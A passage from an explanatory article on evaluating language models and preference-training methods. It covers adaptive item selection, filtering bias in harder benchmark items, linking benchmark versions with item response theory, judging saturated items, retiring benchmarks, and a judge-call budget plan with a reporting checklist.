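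When Xu and colleagues repeated the test with random subsets of the 20 models, the Swiss-style rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as the round-robin ones. They didn't test the design with length control, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage over a fixed opponent would remain. Pairing models of similar strength produces many informative comparisons, but a judge's preferences among such models are also most often circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), so the order of neighbours in the ranking is the least reliable.

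Tournaments also benefit from keeping the judge's probabilities. When Xu and colleagues rounded each probability to a win or a loss before fitting the Bradley-Terry model, two more pairs ended up in the wrong order.

### Matching items to the models' ability

The choice of items can waste as many verdicts as the choice of opponent. *Fluid Benchmarking*, the method that Hofmann and colleagues propose, picks items for each model during the test, as computerised exams do for students. It needs the results of many earlier models, from which it estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination. The test then runs as follows:

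1. Start with a rough estimate of the new model's ability.
2. Choose the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability.
3. Record whether the model gets it right, and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set number of items or the estimate is precise enough.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, and the initial estimate of the model's ability is 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the model gets it right, the estimate rises to 0.40, so the next item has a difficulty near 0.4. If the model gets that item wrong, the estimate falls to 0.07. Each later answer moves the estimate less.

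Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six language models at 61 to 94 points during their initial training, using six benchmarks. The table compares it with the usual practice of scoring accuracy on randomly chosen items. Rank error is the distance between a model's rank predicted from one benchmark and its actual rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Instability is the score's total up-and-down movement during training, relative to its net change.

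| Items | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Instability, random | Instability, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, the advantage in rank error almost disappears, but the scores are still about twice as stable. To separate the effects of scoring and selection, Hofmann and colleagues also used item response theory to score randomly chosen items. The scoring method accounted for most of the improvement in rank error, while adaptive selection accounted for most of the improvement in stability.

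The method also delayed saturation. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around one level, while the adaptive ability estimate kept rising. The method also rarely selected mislabelled items, because they tend to have low discrimination. In tests of 100 MMLU items, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and adaptive selection included 0.01.

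Ending a test at a set precision, rather than after a set number of items, further reduces the items needed. Hofmann and colleagues stopped once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Adaptive selection fails when the benchmark has run out of hard items. The method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that no earlier model solved. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones quickly reaches these items, and the method can't tell which of them are harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the item estimates regularly with newer models.

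Nobody has tested the method on preference methods. Running a reward model on all of RewardBench 2 takes only minutes, so skipping items saves little time. With a judge, each skipped prompt saves money, but estimating how difficult the prompts are requires verdicts on many earlier models against the same opponent. To compare two models, researchers should give both the same items, chosen to be near the ability of both, because separate sets would rule out a prompt-by-prompt comparison.

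### Adding harder items

When the pool has too few hard items, the simplest remedy is to collect new candidates and keep those that current models get wrong. The resulting set is biased against the models used to filter it.

Suppose half the candidate items are easy and half are hard, and models A, B and C are equally good. Each model gets 95% of the easy items and 45% of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent. The table shows their scores on the items that remain.

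| Items kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Those that A gets wrong | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| Those that A or B gets wrong | 33% | 33% | 50% |

If A is an older DPO model that helped to filter the items and C is the new method, the paper would report a gain of at least 17 points even though the two models are equally good. Comparing A with B on the items in the last row is still fair because the filter removed only items that both got right, and those items can't show which model is better.

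Language models usually give different answers when run again, so researchers can discard the answers they used for filtering and generate new ones. In this example, A would then score the same as the others. In practice, some of A's failures are lasting weaknesses, and the filtered set will contain too many items that expose them. A reward model gives the same score every time, so a second run doesn't help. It is safer to filter with models outside the comparison, preferably from other developers. Another option is to choose items by their content, as was done for Arena-Hard.

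Keeping only the items that models fail also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates have wrong labels, and a strong model gets 95% of the rest right. It fails 49 sound items and, if it never agrees with a wrong label, all 20 faulty ones. The share of faulty items rises from 2% before filtering to 29% after. Akhtar and colleagues describe a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. People should therefore check every item that survives the filter, rather than leave the review to a model from the filtering panel.

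Harder items soon become easy for newer models. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, with more answer options and expert review. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that many of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items it analyzed were already easy for 72 models released after June 2024. The items separated these models better than the original MMLU items had separated older ones, but the two groups of models differ too much for a clean comparison. Akhtar and colleagues recommend planning regular updates, for example by rotating hidden subsets of items or having people write new items that current models fail. The second approach needs the same protection against bias as any other filter.

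### Putting old and new versions on one scale

Scores on a new version of a benchmark aren't comparable with scores on the old one. The best solution is to run the old models on the new version, if they are still available. Otherwise, items that appear in both versions can link the two scales.

Suppose the old version has 100 easy items with difficulty −1.5 and 100 medium items with difficulty 0.5. The maintainers replace the easy items with 100 hard ones of difficulty 2.5 and keep the medium ones. An old model has an ability of 1.0 and a new model 1.5. Under the Rasch model, with no guessing, their expected scores are:

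| | Easy items | Medium items (shared) | Hard items | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 92.4% | 62.2% | 18.2% | 77.3% | 40.2% |
| New model | 95.3% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 84.2% | 50.0% |

On the shared items, the new model scores 73.1% and the old one 62.2%, a difference of 0.5 log-odds, which equals their difference in ability. If each model took only the version of its time, the published scores would be 50.0% for the new model and 77.3% for the old one, and the new model would look worse.

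Researchers fit each version to a different group of models and set that group's average ability to 0. If the newer group is 1.2 stronger on average, shared items with a difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale will have a difficulty of −0.7 on the new one. Adding 1.2 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale aligns the two scales. The new model's ability of 0.3 on the new scale then becomes 1.5 on the old one.

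*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) links results from different half-years in a similar way. It sets each item's guessing floor in advance, based on the number of answer options, or at zero if there are none. It estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination once, from all models together. It then holds these values fixed and estimates the abilities of each half-year's models from the items that are still hard for them.

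Linking requires a fair number of shared items. With 100 of them, the standard error of the 0.5 gap is about 0.3 if the gap is estimated from those items alone, and reducing it to 0.2 would take about 230 items. The items also have to stay secret. If the new model had memorised 20 of the 100 shared items, it would score 78.5% on them and its lead would appear to be 0.8 instead of 0.5. Maintainers can check for shared items that have become much easier relative to the others and exclude them from the link.

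For win rates, the equivalent is to compare the old opponent with the new one. If the new opponent beats the old one on 75% of prompts, its odds of winning are 3 to 1. A model that wins 40% against the new opponent has odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying the two gives predicted odds of 2 to 1 against the old opponent, a win rate of 67%.

AlpacaEval's change of opponent and judge shows the risk of relying on this calculation. Log-odds fell by 4.2 for GPT-4, 3.6 for Vicuna-13B and 2.6 for Alpaca-7B, so no single constant links the two versions. Maintainers should therefore change the opponent and the judge at separate times, and run several models of different strengths against both the old and the new opponent.

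### Extracting more from solved items

Two models may solve the same item in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether those differences can predict how the models will do on harder items. It covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

For each half-year, the study treats an item as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year all solved it. For a saturated item, a judge model sees two correct transcripts, including the reasoning and any tool use, and decides which came from the more capable model. The judge compares earlier models of known ability with each other and with the new models. The study uses the earlier models' results to establish how the judge's preferences relate to ability, then uses that relationship to estimate the new models' abilities.

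Across 16 new models, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a simple alternative that gives every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. This is a 5.3-fold reduction in squared error, or a 2.3-fold reduction in typical error, from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5.

The alternative is easy to beat because it assumes no progress. In coding, by the study's own ability estimates, each period's models were on average 1.0 to 1.2 units better than the previous period's. This improvement alone probably accounts for more than half of the alternative's error there. A forecast that simply extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

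Comparing transcripts in pairs worked better than the other methods in the study. Having the judge score each transcript by itself gave an error of 1.01, and predicting from measurable features such as length gave an error of 0.86. By domain, the improvement from pairwise judging was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled the error in coding and more than tripled it in cybersecurity and science. Six closed models, whose reasoning isn't public, were a partial exception, because pairwise judging still beat the simple alternative for all six in coding when reasoning was hidden for every model.

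The method failed when reasoning models appeared. In early 2025, the first ones in the study reached far higher abilities in mathematics than earlier models, and judging calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the error to 3.37, so the length and style of the reasoning can't explain all of it. Pairwise judging did no better than the simple alternative in four of ten earlier and later test periods in mathematics and science.

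This is a serious limitation for preference methods, which often change how a model writes. A judge might mistake a longer or more confident style for greater ability, and the study didn't test models that differ only in their preference training. Ordinary reward models also produce only a score, so there is no transcript to compare. The technique is less useful for supporting a claimed gain than for deciding whether to give a new model a harder test.

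### Retiring a benchmark and publishing item-level results

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that creators decide, while designing a benchmark, when they will revise, expand or retire it. Setting a rule in advance prevents maintainers from keeping a popular test after it has stopped being useful. The paper's saturation index can serve as a warning sign, but its labels aren't meant as strict thresholds.

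A more direct rule would be for maintainers to retire a benchmark as a ranking test when the gap between its best score and its estimated ceiling is less than the smallest gain it would detect 80% of the time. If the two best reward models get different results on 10% of a benchmark's 1,865 items, that gain is about 1.8 points. RewardBench would already qualify for retirement because its best published score is above its estimated ceiling, though it could still serve as a minimum check.

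The maintainers of a win-rate benchmark could replace the opponent when the share of informative prompts among the leading models falls below 30% in two successive checks. At that point, finding 617 informative prompts would take more than 2,000 in total. Announcing the threshold before anyone knows which models it will affect matters more than its exact value.

Most of these steps depend on item-level results, because totals can't provide the share of informative items, item difficulties or links between versions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes publishing each item with the model's exact input, settings, response and score. For a win rate, the record should also include the opponent's answer, the order of the two answers and the judge's verdict. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have released about 900,000 such verdicts.

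The paper gives an example of a flaw that only item-level results could expose. One task in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests, asks questions such as which animal a wolf named Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models solved them, the groups largely matched the correct answers, with almost all the "wolf" items in one group and almost all the "sheep" items in another. Models' scores therefore partly reflected which animals they tended to name, as well as their skill at deduction.

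One objection is that published items will end up in training data. The paper suggests holding some items back, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a delay. With these measures, though, outsiders can't check a result until they get access. Another objection is the extra work. The models' responses already exist by the time a paper reports a score, so the work is mainly converting, checking and uploading them. For a paper on one preference method, that takes little effort compared with training the models.

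### A plan for 10,000 judge calls

Suppose a team has developed a variant of DPO and has a budget of 10,000 calls to a judge model. It has already tuned DPO and the variant equally, using other prompts, and has trained each with five random seeds. Judging each comparison in both orders takes two calls, so the budget covers 5,000 comparisons.

| Purpose | Comparisons | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 3 candidate opponents, 3 models, 30 prompts | 270 | 540 |
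| New method against DPO: 5 pairs of runs, 750 prompts each | 3,750 | 7,500 |
| Chosen opponent against 3 models, 300 prompts | 900 | 1,800 |
| Repeat with reworded judge instructions | 80 | 160 |
| Total | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Three-quarters of the budget goes to the direct comparison, because it tests the paper's main claim. Each pair of runs gets a different set of 750 prompts, so the five win rates vary independently and a t-test on them accounts for variation across both prompts and training runs. If 20% of comparisons are ties and the new method is 0.2 log-odds better, its expected win rate is 54%. If the true win rate also varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average is about 1.2 points, and a one-sided 5% test has nearly a 90% chance of detecting the gain.

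If the team used all 3,750 prompts on a single pair of runs, the standard error would be 2.1 points. A test over prompts would give only 0.7 points, because it can't measure the variation between runs.

The three models that face the outside opponent are the starting checkpoint, one DPO run and one run of the new method. With 300 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of almost 6 points. This is too imprecise to compare the two methods, but enough to show roughly how good the models are and whether DPO did worse than the starting checkpoint.

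The team should also have people evaluate a random sample of about 200 of the direct comparisons, because more judge calls won't reveal whether the judge favours one method's style. This human evaluation requires a separate budget. A team with only 2,000 judge calls should drop the outside opponent before it drops the repeated training runs.

### Reporting checklist

A paper that claims a gain from a preference method should report:

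- the main comparison, chosen before the team saw the results, and the number of other variants, benchmarks and judges it tried
- the starting checkpoint, training data, range of settings and number of runs for each method, including failed runs
- the score of the starting checkpoint on the same test
- how the team chose the prompts, and whether any tested model helped to filter them
- the opponent and its informative share for the models under test
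- the judge's version and instructions, its treatment of order and ties, and its agreement with people
- the number of informative comparisons and how many each model won
- a margin of error that covers training runs as well as prompts
- average answer lengths, with win rates before and after any length correction
- the exact version of the benchmark, including any items the team removed or reformatted
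- item-level results, or the date and conditions of their release
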